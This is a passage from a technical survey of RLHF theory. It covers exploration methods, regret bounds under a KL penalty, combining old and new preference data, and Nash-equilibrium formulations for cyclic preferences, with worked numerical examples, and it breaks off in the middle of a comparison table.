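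When the reference model does have reasonable coverage, their algorithm SpannerSampling is efficient in both respects:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the reference policy. Have a pair rated only if its feature difference is still uncertain, given the pairs already rated.
2. Fit a reward to all the ratings. Treat the estimated reward difference as zero wherever the uncertainty is still above the threshold.
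3. Sample from the Gibbs policy of this reward by generating responses from the reference policy and rejecting most of them. Have each accepted response rated alongside an ordinary reference response, and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return an equal mixture of the resulting policies.

Only a limited number of pairs can exceed the threshold in step 1, however many the learner draws, by the same determinant argument as before. Extra computation therefore improves coverage without using more labels. Setting uncertain differences to zero in step 2 limits step 3 to about C* draws for each accepted response.

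For ε at most 1/η, the number of ratings is of order ηR²d²/ε. This is again the fast rate, and it does not depend on C*. The number of generated responses is of order C*η²R² times the square of the number of ratings. With d = 100, R = 1, η = 10 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs a million ratings and 10^14 × C* generated responses, before constants and logarithms. It runs in polynomial time when C* is moderate, but no one could run it at these values. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial can be improved and how to extend the method beyond policies that are linear in known features.

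They also prove a limit on methods such as XPO, which explore by changing the training loss and then sampling from the trained policy. Under a standard conjecture about the hardness of logical satisfiability problems, no such method can both use few labels and run in polynomial time on every problem with linear features, even if the running time may grow polynomially with e^η. In their construction, finding the parameters of a policy that explores well requires solving a hard satisfiability problem. SpannerSampling avoids this step by filtering the reference model's responses instead of looking for a single policy that produces informative ones.

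XPO may still work in practice despite this worst-case result, since developers routinely train neural networks on losses that nobody can minimise efficiently in general. But XPO's label count assumes an exact minimisation, which gradient descent may not achieve. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as the penalty weakens, which is also when deliberate exploration can help most.

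## When sampling from the current policy explores enough

Bonuses, enhancers and modified losses all require computation that is hard to do for a language model. Greedy sampling does without them, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* contains the first proof that this can be enough. Starting with the reference policy as the current policy, the learner repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
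2. Get a label from the preference oracle.
3. Refit the reward by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
4. Make the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward the new current policy.

A "greedy" learner uses its estimate without adding a bonus for uncertainty. With the KL penalty, it still samples responses at random, so it does not always pick the one with the highest estimate. In an ordinary bandit problem without the penalty, a greedy learner always picks that response. If the better of two responses gets a few unlucky ratings early on, this learner may never try it again.

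### Why no response disappears

Suppose that all candidate rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(η r(x,a)) lies between 1 and e^η. So does Z(x), which is the average of exp(η r) over the reference policy's responses. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−η) ≤ π_r(a|x) / π0(a|x) ≤ e^η.

It follows that two Gibbs policies can differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) in the probability they give any response.

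In the earlier four-response example, the reference policy produces the best response, C, once in 1,000 draws. At η = 1, no reward estimate can make C rarer than one in 2,718 draws. At η = 10, the limit is one in 22 million, so it offers no practical protection.

The upper limit also means that when η is small, a response that the reference policy hardly ever produces stays rare under the optimal policy, so it has little effect on the best attainable value.

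### Three steps to logarithmic regret

The 2025 paper proves a regret bound that grows as log T but still contains the eluder dimension d_E, along with a factor exponential in η. Wang and colleagues keep the algorithm and remove d_E. For a class of |R| candidate rewards, their bound under the Bradley–Terry model is of order

η e^(2η) log T log(|R|T/δ).

The first step of the proof applies the squared-error lemma of Zhao and colleagues to Δ_t, the error of the reward estimate in round t. Let π′_t be the lemma's Gibbs policy between the estimate and the truth. Wang and colleagues shift the estimate on each prompt so that its average error is zero under the reference policy. The loss in round t is then at most ηS_t, where

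S_t = E[(Δ_t(x,a1) − Δ_t(x,a2))²], with a1 from π′_t and a2 from π0.

The second step bounds S_t using past data. Let E_i be the average when a1 comes from π_i, the policy of round i, and a2 from π0. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t from 2 to T,

Σ_{i<t} E_i[(Δ_t(x,a1) − Δ_t(x,a2))²] ≤ 24e² log(2|R|T³/δ).

The factor e² comes from the slope of the sigmoid. Nobody knows π′_t, but it and π_i are both Gibbs policies, so S_t is at most e^(2η) times each of the t − 1 terms in the sum. It is therefore at most e^(2η) times their average:

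S_t ≤ 24 e^(2+2η) log(2|R|T³/δ) / (t − 1).

The third step adds up the rounds. The sum of 1/(t − 1) from t = 2 to T is at most 1 + log T, and the first round costs at most 4η, so

regret ≤ 4η + 24η e^(2+2η) (1 + log T) log(2|R|T³/δ).

The bound doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, because every past round tests the current estimate on all the responses that matter, up to a factor of at most e^(2η). Suppose that one of 10,000 equally likely responses has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and the learner has one candidate reward for each possibility. Then log |R| is only 9.2, but the eluder dimension is at least about 10,000, since any untried response might be the good one. If the learner never finds that response, its regret per round is about 0.00007 at η = 1, which gives it little reason to search, but 0.12 at η = 10.

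The regret still depends on the complexity of the reward class through log |R|. For a reward linear in d features, the corresponding term is of order d, up to logarithms, so the regret grows as d, compared with d² for the optimistic algorithm. Dividing the regret by T shows that reaching an average suboptimality of ε takes about η e^(2η) log |R| / ε comparisons, up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues except for the exponential factor.

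The bounded ratio comes from the KL penalty. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends greedy sampling to other strongly convex penalties, but requires an assumption about how well the responses cover the feature space.

### How much of the exploration comes from the reference policy

The reference policy is the Gibbs policy for a constant reward, so the second step would work just as well if both responses in every pair came from it. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that data sampled from the current policy is more informative than the same amount of data from the reference policy. It does show that a developer can serve users with the current policy and keep learning from labels on its responses.

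For comparisons, e^η can also replace e^(2η) in the bound, because one response in each pair comes from the reference policy π0. Whatever policy produces a1, the mean of (Δ_t(x,a1) − Δ_t(x,a2))² is at least the variance of Δ_t under π0. As shown earlier, the loss is at most η/2 times the largest variance of Δ_t under the Gibbs policies between the truth and the estimate, and each of these variances is at most e^η times the variance under π0.

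The 2025 paper leaves open whether an exponential factor is necessary. A variant of the two-response example by Xie and colleagues suggests that it is necessary for this algorithm. In this variant, the good response has reward 1, the poor one has reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good one with probability e^(−η). The optimal policy would use the good response about half the time. Comparing the poor response with itself gives no information about the good one, so the learner may keep estimating that the two are equal and sampling from the reference policy. At η = 10, the good response first appears after about 11,000 rounds on average, and each of those rounds adds about 0.07 to the regret. An optimistic learner would soon try the good response in about half of its rounds.

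### Where optimism has the better bound

The upper-confidence bound on regret is of order η d_E log(|R|T/δ). Cancelling the common factors shows that the published greedy bound is smaller when

e^(2η) log T < d_E.

The table gives the left-hand side for T = 1,000,000.

| η | KL weight, 1/η | Eluder dimension above which greedy has the better bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 | 102 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 754 |
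| 5 | 0.2 | 304,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.7 billion |

For a reward that is linear in d features, the eluder dimension is about d times a logarithm, which roughly cancels log T. The greedy bound is then better when η is below half the logarithm of d, which is about 2.3 for 100 features and 4.2 for 4,096. With e^η in place of e^(2η), these limits double, and the last entry in the table falls to about 304,000. A KL weight of 0.1 is a common default, so the optimistic bound is better at ordinary settings unless the reward class is very rich. When the penalty is very weak, the optimistic bound also stops growing with η, at about √(d_E T).

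These are upper bounds, so a method with a smaller bound does not necessarily have smaller regret. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and η = 1, the explicit greedy bound on regret over a million rounds is 1.2 million, whereas a model that never trained would have a regret of at most 125,000. The greedy bound falls below the untrained model's maximum regret only after about 12.5 million comparisons, or about 4 × 10^15 at η = 10. The bound shows how greedy sampling weakens as η grows, but it is not useful for choosing between two methods at a given number of comparisons.

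When the feedback consists of comparisons, the two methods differ only in how they choose the second response. In the upper-confidence version by Wang and colleagues, the first response still comes from the greedy policy, and the learner chooses the second to make the difference in reward between them as uncertain as possible. A developer has to decide whether choosing the second response this way is worth the computation.

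### What the simulations can show

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with the upper-confidence algorithm on a synthetic problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η. As η grew, greedy sampling tended to keep choosing poor responses, and the upper-confidence algorithm eventually did better.

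This agrees with the direction of the theory, but the problem is too small to test the theory's main claim that greedy sampling avoids a large eluder dimension. With nine prompt–response pairs, the eluder dimension over 5,000 rounds is at most about 70. The left-hand side of the condition above is 63 at η = 1 and about 3,400 at η = 3, so the bounds favour optimism at every tested value from 3 upwards. The learner also received ratings instead of comparisons, and the true reward was one of only five candidates. A language model has far more possible responses, and its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward.

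An earlier simulation in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* did use comparisons, with six responses, a linear reward and η = 1. Regret grew at a similar rate with and without optimism, but total regret was slightly higher with greedy sampling. The size of the bonus may explain why the two experiments disagree about small η. The 2025 experiment multiplied the uncertainty by 0.3 or 0.5. The analysis by Wang and colleagues would give a coefficient of about 15 for their problem at δ = 0.05. If they used that coefficient in their simulation, their optimistic learner explored much more than it needed to under a strong penalty.

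### When only the top response matters

Every error in the policy's probabilities adds to regularised regret, even when the reward model already ranks the best response first. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their true rewards differ by 0.5, and the learner estimates a difference of 0.3. At η = 1, the policy's regularised regret is about 0.005, even though the learner ranks the two responses correctly.

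Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses a greedy process that draws all responses from the current policy. Kang counts a loss only when the top-ranked response is wrong, and the total expected loss then stays bounded however long the process runs. Under Kang's assumptions, every reward that picks a wrong response fits the data worse by at least a fixed average amount. The chance that the learner still prefers such a reward therefore falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so its sum over all rounds is finite. For a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the number of comparisons needed grows only as log(1/ε).

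This may help explain why reward models become useful for ranking answers sooner than the logarithmic bounds suggest. But Kang assumes that, under every candidate reward and on almost every prompt, one response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Free text rarely meets this condition, because changing a word or two often produces an answer that is just as good.

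## Combining an existing dataset with new comparisons

Developers often have a dataset of comparisons and a budget for more. They must decide how many new labels to buy and which policies should generate the responses. The old labels are already paid for, so the aim is to reach suboptimality ε with as few new ones as possible.

### Taking the second response from the reference policy

The hybrid algorithm of Xiong and colleagues simplifies their online one. In each batch, the learner fits a linear reward to all the old and new comparisons, then draws one response from the Gibbs policy of that reward and the other from a fixed policy π_ref, usually the reference policy π0. The algorithm has no enhancer, so the learner doesn't have to compute its uncertainty.

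Let θ_t be the estimate in batch t and π_t its Gibbs policy. Let z* be the average features of the optimal policy's responses minus those of π_ref's, and let z_t be the same difference for π_t. Then

J(π*) − J(π_t) = ⟨θ_t − θ*, z_t⟩ + ⟨θ* − θ_t, z*⟩ − (1/η) KL(π*‖π_t).

The term with z_t is the online part of the bound. It is the error in the reward difference between π_t and π_ref, and the learner collects labels on exactly such pairs. By the same determinant argument as in the online analysis, this term is of order √(d/(γ²m)) in at least one of about d log d batches of size m. The term with z* is the offline part. The learner cannot sample from π*, so the old data have to cover it. The partial-coverage assumption is

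n_new^(1−α) √(z*ᵀ Σ_off⁻¹ z*) ≤ C_cov,

where n_new is the total number of new comparisons, Σ_off is the matrix of feature differences in the old data, and α lies between 0 and 1. The old data need to be informative only in the direction z*, not in the whole feature space. When the two datasets are about equally large, α is about 1/2. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic because it was roughly true of LLaMA 2. The number of new comparisons is then of order

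(d² + d C_cov²) / (γ²ε²).

Suppose the old pairs vary only a tenth as much as z* in that direction, so C_cov² is about 100. With d = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, each part contributes 26 million comparisons. The purely online bound was 26 million without any old data, and the hybrid bound can never be smaller than that. In this analysis, the dataset therefore makes the algorithm simpler but does not reduce the number of labels needed.

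The offline part of the bound also depends only on the old data. With LLaMA 2's 1.5 million old comparisons, it would stay at about 0.4 in this example, however many new labels the developer buys. Xiong and colleagues call the bound conservative because it leaves out the coverage that new labels add as π_t approaches π*. The learner in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* compares the same two policies without an old dataset, but its guarantee contains a factor exponential in η.

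### Two batches, and why coverage adds instead of multiplying

Zhao and colleagues need only two rounds of labelling:

1. Get m labels on pairs of responses from π0.
2. Fit a reward by maximum likelihood and form its Gibbs policy.
3. Get n labels on pairs in which both responses come from this intermediate policy.
4. Refit the reward to all m + n comparisons and output its Gibbs policy.

The analysis uses the all-policy coverage measure, called D²_max earlier and D² here. After the first batch, the mean squared error under π0 is of order 1/m, so the squared error on any single response is at most of order D²/m. With m = η²D², no reward is wrong by more than about 1/η, apart from a shift that depends on the prompt alone. As explained earlier, when errors are this small, the squared-error lemma applies with labels on the intermediate policy's responses. These labels reduce the loss to order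 η/n, so n = η/ε is enough for a loss of order ε.

The first batch only has to make the intermediate policy roughly right, and its size does not depend on ε. The total number of comparisons is η²D² + η/ε, multiplied by e^B log N. If every response came from π0, the loss could be as large as ηD²/n, and the learner would need ηD²/ε comparisons. The table shows both counts for η = 10 and D² = 100, leaving out constants and the common factors.

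| Target ε | First stage, η²D² | Second stage, η/ε | Total | All from π0, ηD²/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 10,000,000 |

At ε = 0.001, the two stages contribute equally to the bound. The second stage contributes more for smaller ε, and the first contributes more for larger ε. When ε is above 1/η, which is 0.1 here, a single batch from π0 has the smaller bound.

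An existing dataset can serve as the first stage. If it contains about η²D² comparisons of responses from π0, the developer needs to collect only the η/ε comparisons of the second stage. The responses can also come from other models, provided that D² is measured under the distribution that produced them.

Coverage of every response is a demanding condition. In the earlier four-response example, D² is 1,000, so the first stage takes 100,000 comparisons at η = 10, although about 60 direct comparisons would separate C from B. Zhao and colleagues also consider a condition that only limits how much likelier a response can become under policies close to π0. If C_loc is the largest such ratio, the bound is again a product, C_loc η/ε. The first stage requires control of the error on each response, but this condition controls only the average error under those policies. They leave open whether the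 bound can be a sum under this condition.

### Later results: coverage as a threshold

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, get a similar separation for the Gibbs policies of linear rewards. Each policy's parameter vector is η times the reward's and has length at most R, so R is of order η when rewards are bounded. A coefficient C measures how poorly a policy within distance R of the optimal policy can cover it, and can be as large as e^R.

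They prove that, in the worst case, a learner with labels only on π0's responses needs of the order of C/κ² comparisons to estimate the parameters to within κ. On-policy DPO draws each new batch from the latest policy, with no exploration bonus. It needs about

max( R²/κ², C log(R/κ) ),

leaving out powers of d. With R = 10, C = e^10 and κ = 0.1, these figures are 2.2 million and 100,000. Since suboptimality is at most of order κ²/η, the term R²/κ² corresponds to η/ε, the size of Zhao and colleagues' second stage.

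Each batch needs at least about C comparisons. The next policy then covers the optimal policy better, which makes the next batch more informative. Old data from π0 can replace the first batch. If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the optimum, the best schedule starts with a large batch, uses smaller later batches, and ends with another large one for precision.

Kim and colleagues also give a version that removes C. Half of each batch comes from the latest policy and half from a fixed design, a distribution over prompts and responses chosen before training so that no reward difference stays very uncertain. Two rounds of about dR²/κ² comparisons are enough, whereas Xiong and colleagues' online algorithm needs about d rounds and a new enhancer in each. However, the theorem requires κ to be below about 1/d, so for d = 100 and R = 10 each round needs at least 100 million comparisons.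 Computing the design also requires the features of every response to every prompt, so the method suits a fixed list of candidates better than free text.

### How many new labels can an old one save?

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HPO) adds old comparisons to XPO, the optimistic version of DPO. In every round the learner draws k old pairs at random and minimises an XPO-style loss over these and all the new comparisons. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that log(π/π0) is bounded for every policy in it. They make no coverage assumption. For linear rewards and k of the same order as the number of new comparisons T, their bound on T is of order

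R² e^(4R) d d_hyb / ε²,

where R is now the reward range and d_hyb is the number of feature directions that the old data barely explore. They also prove that a purely offline or purely online learner needs at least the order of d²/ε² comparisons in the worst case. They conclude that HPO beats both whenever d_hyb is well below d. If the old data miss 10 of 100 directions, for example, d d_hyb is a tenth of d².

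The lower bounds match HPO's upper bound in d and ε only when d_hyb = d, and they do not apply to the hybrid problem. There is also reason to doubt the saving, because an online learner could use half its labels to build a dataset covering all d directions and then run HPO with the other half. If the HPO bound were right, this learner would beat the lower bound for online learning.

The problem is a step in the proof that treats well-covered directions as contributing nothing to the bound. When k = T, the proof's formula gives an average contribution of at least about log(1 + d) per direction, or 4.6 for d = 100, however good the data are. A larger k reduces this contribution but increases another factor in the bound, 1 + k/T.

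By the same thought experiment, any hybrid method needs at least on the order of d²/ε² old and new labels in total in the worst case, so an old comparison can replace at most about one new one. This limit applies to data that the learner could have collected without help. Data from someone who already knows what good behaviour looks like can be worth more. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that start from expert demonstrations and then ask for preferences. In its bound, the regret of the online phase approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

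The lower bounds of Bose and colleagues also let the penalty be as weak as the worst case requires. At a fixed η, the optimistic method for linear rewards needs about ηd²/ε samples. HPO's figure is smaller only if d_hyb is below ηdε, a threshold that equals 1 for η = 10, d = 100 and ε = 0.001.

A worst-case limit doesn't rule out gains on ordinary problems, and HPO did well in simulation. Bose and colleagues used 500 possible responses, 100 features and 500 old pairs from the reference policy. Offline methods trained on those pairs produced poor policies. HPO had lower suboptimality than every offline and online baseline at the same total number of comparisons, including the old ones.

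### Mixed data in language-model experiments

Xiong and colleagues tested their hybrid method on a 3-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model as the labeller. Offline DPO, trained on 77,000 old comparisons, reached an average reward of 2.15. The hybrid method, trained on 25,000 old comparisons and 52,000 new ones, reached 2.67. A third method reached 2.59 without any new labels from the labeller. It generated new responses and labelled them with a reward model trained on the old data. Most of the improvement over DPO may therefore come from training on new responses rather than from the labeller's new labels.

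*AIR* (2025) compares ways of pairing responses, using four pairs per prompt. Half the responses came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before preference training, and half from other models. Pairing one of the Llama model's responses with each outside response gave the best results, 1.38 points above pairs of outside responses and 2.56 above pairs of the model's own. Because the model had not had preference training, its "on-policy" pairs correspond to data from π0, and their lower score is not evidence against sampling from an improved policy later.

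The type of task may matter too. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), responses from the current policy helped mainly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended ones such as creative writing.

A developer may have old reward models rather than old comparisons. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) shows that under the KL penalty, a policy's suboptimality determines how well it covers the optimal policy. A policy trained on an imperfect reward model can therefore be a good source of responses if it performs well. The practical version of the paper's method chooses among such policies by their win rates.

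### Which regime has the better guarantee

The choice depends on coverage, which a developer cannot observe directly. A developer can partly check it by training a policy on the old data, labelling a few hundred pairs of its responses, and testing whether the reward model predicts these labels as well as it predicts held-out old ones. A large drop in accuracy means the old data do not cover the new policy. The check cannot reveal good responses that neither the new policy nor the one behind the old data produces.

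Ji and colleagues describe coverage of the optimal policy as necessary and sufficient for offline learning in the KL-regularised problem, but offline learning is the better choice only if old labels are plentiful. With η = 10, ε = 0.001 and both coverage measures equal to 100, it needs about a million old comparisons, whereas a developer with 10,000 could buy 10,000 more and use the two-stage method. When the old data are poor, a hybrid method should do no worse than a method that ignores them. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) gives such a guarantee, which reduces to the online one when the data are of low quality.

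The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors for the reward range. N is the covering number of the reward class, d_E is its eluder dimension, and D*² measures coverage of the optimal policy alone. For linear rewards, the penalty counts as strong when η is below about half the logarithm of d.

| Coverage by the old data | Better guarantee | Old comparisons needed | New comparisons to buy | Price |
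|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: the optimal policy's responses, with plenty of labels | Offline learning with pessimism | η D*² log N / ε | None | A usable estimate of uncertainty |
| Partial: every reward known to within about 1/η, but too few labels for ε | Hybrid: the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues | η² D² log N | η log N / ε | Coverage of all responses, and one more round of labelling |
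| Poor, with a strong penalty | Online: greedy sampling, as analysed by Wang and colleagues | None | η e^(2η) log N / ε | Frequent retraining, and a cost that explodes as η grows |
| Poor, with a weak penalty | Online: optimistic exploration | None | η d_E log N / ε | A bonus that is hard to compute for text, and possibly a huge number of generated responses |

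## Preferences without a reward: the game between two language models

The results so far assume that each response has a reward, so the responses to a prompt can be ranked. Some preferences are cyclic and can't be ranked this way. Suppose that for one prompt, response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

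A learner can still fit Bradley–Terry rewards to such labels, but the result depends on which pairs the labellers saw. If they saw each pair equally often, the three fitted rewards are equal and every predicted win rate is 50%. If both responses come from a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fitted rewards are 0, −0.90 and 0.13. These rewards predict that C beats B 74% of the time, but C actually loses to B 80% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward changes with the policy that generated the pairs, even with unlimited labels.

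### How consistent people produce a cycle

A cycle can appear even if every person has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A preference oracle that asks a random person each time therefore has cyclic preferences.

This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if there are no exact ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter because its log-odds must add up. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A must beat C 83% of the time.

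How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings vary. With three responses, Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings give a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. However, they assume that labellers draw their rankings at random from a model in which no response can stand out as the number of responses grows. This assumption fits questions with many similarly good answers better than questions with one correct answer.

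Evidence from trained models is weaker. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) describes one result as non-transitive. One model beat the reference model less often than a second model did (71.9% against 72.8%), but won 53.6% of direct comparisons with the second. These results still give a consistent order, with the first model above the second and both above the reference. Averaging over responses can also produce this pattern even when every individual comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model.

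### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues replace the reward with a game between two policies. Each player chooses a policy, and the payoff is the chance that the first player's response beats the second player's. Both players pay the KL penalty. In the notation of Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, which uses the same η as here, the payoff is

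J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π0) + (1/η) KL(π′‖π0).

The first player maximises J and the second minimises it. The chances that π beats π′ and that π′ beats π sum to 1, so J(π, π′) + J(π′, π) = 1 and J(π, π) = 1/2.

Fix the opponent π′. The last term is then a constant, and the first player has an ordinary KL-regularised reward problem in which the reward of a response is its win rate against π′. The solution, called the best response to π′, is a Gibbs policy:

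BR(π′)(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(η P(a beats π′)).

The suboptimality ε of a policy π in the game is the most that a rival can gain over 1/2 by playing against it. By the identity for Gibbs policies derived earlier, this is (1/η) KL(π‖BR(π)), averaged over prompts. The duality gap compares the best payoff against π with the worst payoff π can receive:

max_ν J(ν, π) − min_ν J(π, ν) = (2/η) KL(π‖BR(π)).

It is therefore twice the suboptimality, and is zero exactly when π is the best response to itself. In the cyclic example with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the untrained policy has a suboptimality of 0.005 at η = 1 and 0.034 at η = 10. As with rewards, a guarantee of ε = 0.05 would be useless here, because the untrained policy already meets it.

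### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

J is concave in π and convex in π′, so a standard minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, a pair of policies π and ν that are best responses to each other. Dividing one best-response formula by the other and taking logarithms gives

log π(a) − log ν(a) = η [P(a beats ν) − P(a beats π)] + constant.

Multiply both sides by π(a) − ν(a) and add over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π‖ν) + KL(ν‖π), and the right side becomes

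η [P(π beats ν) + P(ν beats π) − P(π beats π) − P(ν beats ν)] = η [1 − 1/2 − 1/2] = 0.

Both divergences must then be zero, so the two players use the same policy. If two different equilibria existed, the same calculation would apply to their policies, with the sign of the right side reversed, and would show that they are equal. Munos and colleagues' uniqueness proof relies on the same cancellation. The single equilibrium policy π*, the regularised Nash policy, satisfies

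π*(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(η P(a beats π*)).

In the cyclic example at η = 1, the solution is about (0.630, 0.258, 0.112). A's win rate against this policy is 0.5 × 0.630 + 0.8 × 0.258 + 0.2 × 0.112 = 0.544, and the win rates of B and C are 0.345 and 0.612. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its response's win rate gives 1.034, 0.423 and 0.184. Dividing these by their sum returns the same policy, which confirms the solution.

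| η | A | B | C | Highest win rate of any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.258 | 0.112 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.302 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.346 | 0.314 | 0.340 | 51% |

The best rival in each row always answers with C, which does well because the policy chooses A most often. If the reference policy is uniform, the Nash policy is uniform for every η, because each response wins exactly half the time against a uniform policy.

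### Getting the reward problem back

Suppose the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal r(a) − r(a′), and the objective splits into

[E_π r − (1/η) KL(π‖π0)] − [E_π′ r − (1/η) KL(π′‖π0)].

As Ye and colleagues point out, each player then maximises the regularised value from the reward problem, whatever the opponent does, so the equilibrium is the Gibbs policy of r. The uniqueness argument still works with log-odds because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the payoff.

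Ye and colleagues keep the probability as the payoff, mostly for historical reasons. One advantage is that it stays between 0 and 1, whereas log-odds grow without limit as a comparison becomes one-sided. But the two payoffs give different policies at the same η, even when a reward exists. In the earlier example with rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the Gibbs policy at η = 10 picks the third response 98% of the time, but the Nash policy with probability payoffs picks it only 36% of the time. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a difference in reward becomes a difference in win rate about a quarter as large. Switching from rewards to win rates without changing η effectively makes the penalty about four times as strong.

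### Computing the equilibrium when preferences are known

If the preference function is known, the only problem is computing π*. One method is to start from π0 and repeatedly replace the policy with the best response to it. In the cyclic example, this works well at η = 1, where the first step gives (0.634, 0.257, 0.109). It fails at η = 10, where the successive policies mostly choose A (78%), then C (66%), then B (74%), then A again (88%), and never converge.

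In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) give a condition under which repeated best responses converge. Let D be the error in the best approximation of η(P(a beats a′) − 1/2) by a function of a plus a function of a′. D measures how far the payoff is from one that a reward could produce. If D is below 1, each best response multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most D. In the cyclic example D = 0.3η, so convergence is guaranteed for η below about 3.3.

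Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, takes smaller steps and changes the opponent. With step size s, each iteration does the following:

1. Form a mixture m of the current policy and the reference policy, with m(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−s/η) π0(a)^(s/η).
2. Find each response's win rate against m.
3. Set π_{t+1}(a) ∝ m(a) exp(s P(a beats m)).

The proof uses the fact that π* scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, including m. It follows that

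KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − s/η) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2s².

Choosing s = 2η/(t + 2) in iteration t gives KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8η²/(T + 1). This bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, and it applies to the final policy. Many older methods for games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing every past version of the language model, which is impractical. However, drawing a whole text from the mixture m is difficult, so in their experiments Munos and colleagues mixed the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

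### Self-play and the proximal-point method

Self-play uses the current policy as its own opponent. One version, online identity preference optimisation (online IPO), starts from a consequence of the fixed point. For any two responses,

log(π*(a)/π0(a)) − log(π*(a′)/π0(a′)) = η [P(a beats π*) − P(a′ beats π*)].

Online IPO trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, with the current policy in place of π* on the right. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that when both responses come from the current policy, online IPO's sampled gradients match those of a simple self-play policy gradient, apart from scaling and clipping.

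They also analyse policies with trainable parameters, whereas most earlier theory treats the probability of each response as a separate number. With exact gradients, the suboptimality shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by what the model can represent. The theorem requires the penalty to be strong enough relative to how quickly the policy changes with its parameters. With sampled gradients, it also requires batches to grow during training, because the opponent changes at every step.

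The proximal-point method removes the condition on the penalty. It adds a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a saved copy of itself, solves the resulting game approximately by self-play, and then replaces the saved copy with the solution. In the cyclic example at η = 10, the original penalty has weight 0.1. A second penalty of weight 0.9 brings the total to 1, so repeated best responses converge in each inner game, as they do at η = 1. If every inner game is solved exactly, the cancellation used above shows that each replacement reduces KL(π*‖π) by at least 10%. Tiapkin and colleagues' practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past parameters as the saved copy.

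### Faster rates and what they require

EGPO evaluates the opponent twice per iteration. It first takes a trial step against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy. This dampens the cycling that keeps repeated best responses from converging. Zhou and colleagues prove that KL(π*‖π_T) shrinks in proportion to (1 − s/η)^T, but the step size s must be below 1/(1/η + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. For free text, N is so large that the permitted step is too small for the guarantee to have practical value. The method also needs pairs of responses drawn uniformly, which Zhou and colleagues approximate by sampling from the model at a high temperature.

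Koriyama and Liang give a mirror-descent method whose rate depends on D instead of N. In each iteration the opponent plays its best response, and the policy then takes a step against it while staying close to both π0 and its previous version. The divergence falls by a factor of 1 + 1/D² per iteration. The developer has to estimate D to choose the right step size, and sampling again involves a mixture of two policies.

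The table compares the guarantees. The third column gives the number of iterations after which each bound implies that KL(π*‖π) is below 0.001 in the cyclic example, when η = 10 and iteration starts from the reference policy.

| Method | Guarantee for the latest policy | Iterations in the example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | 8η²/(T + 1) | 800,000 | Sampling from a mixture of policies |
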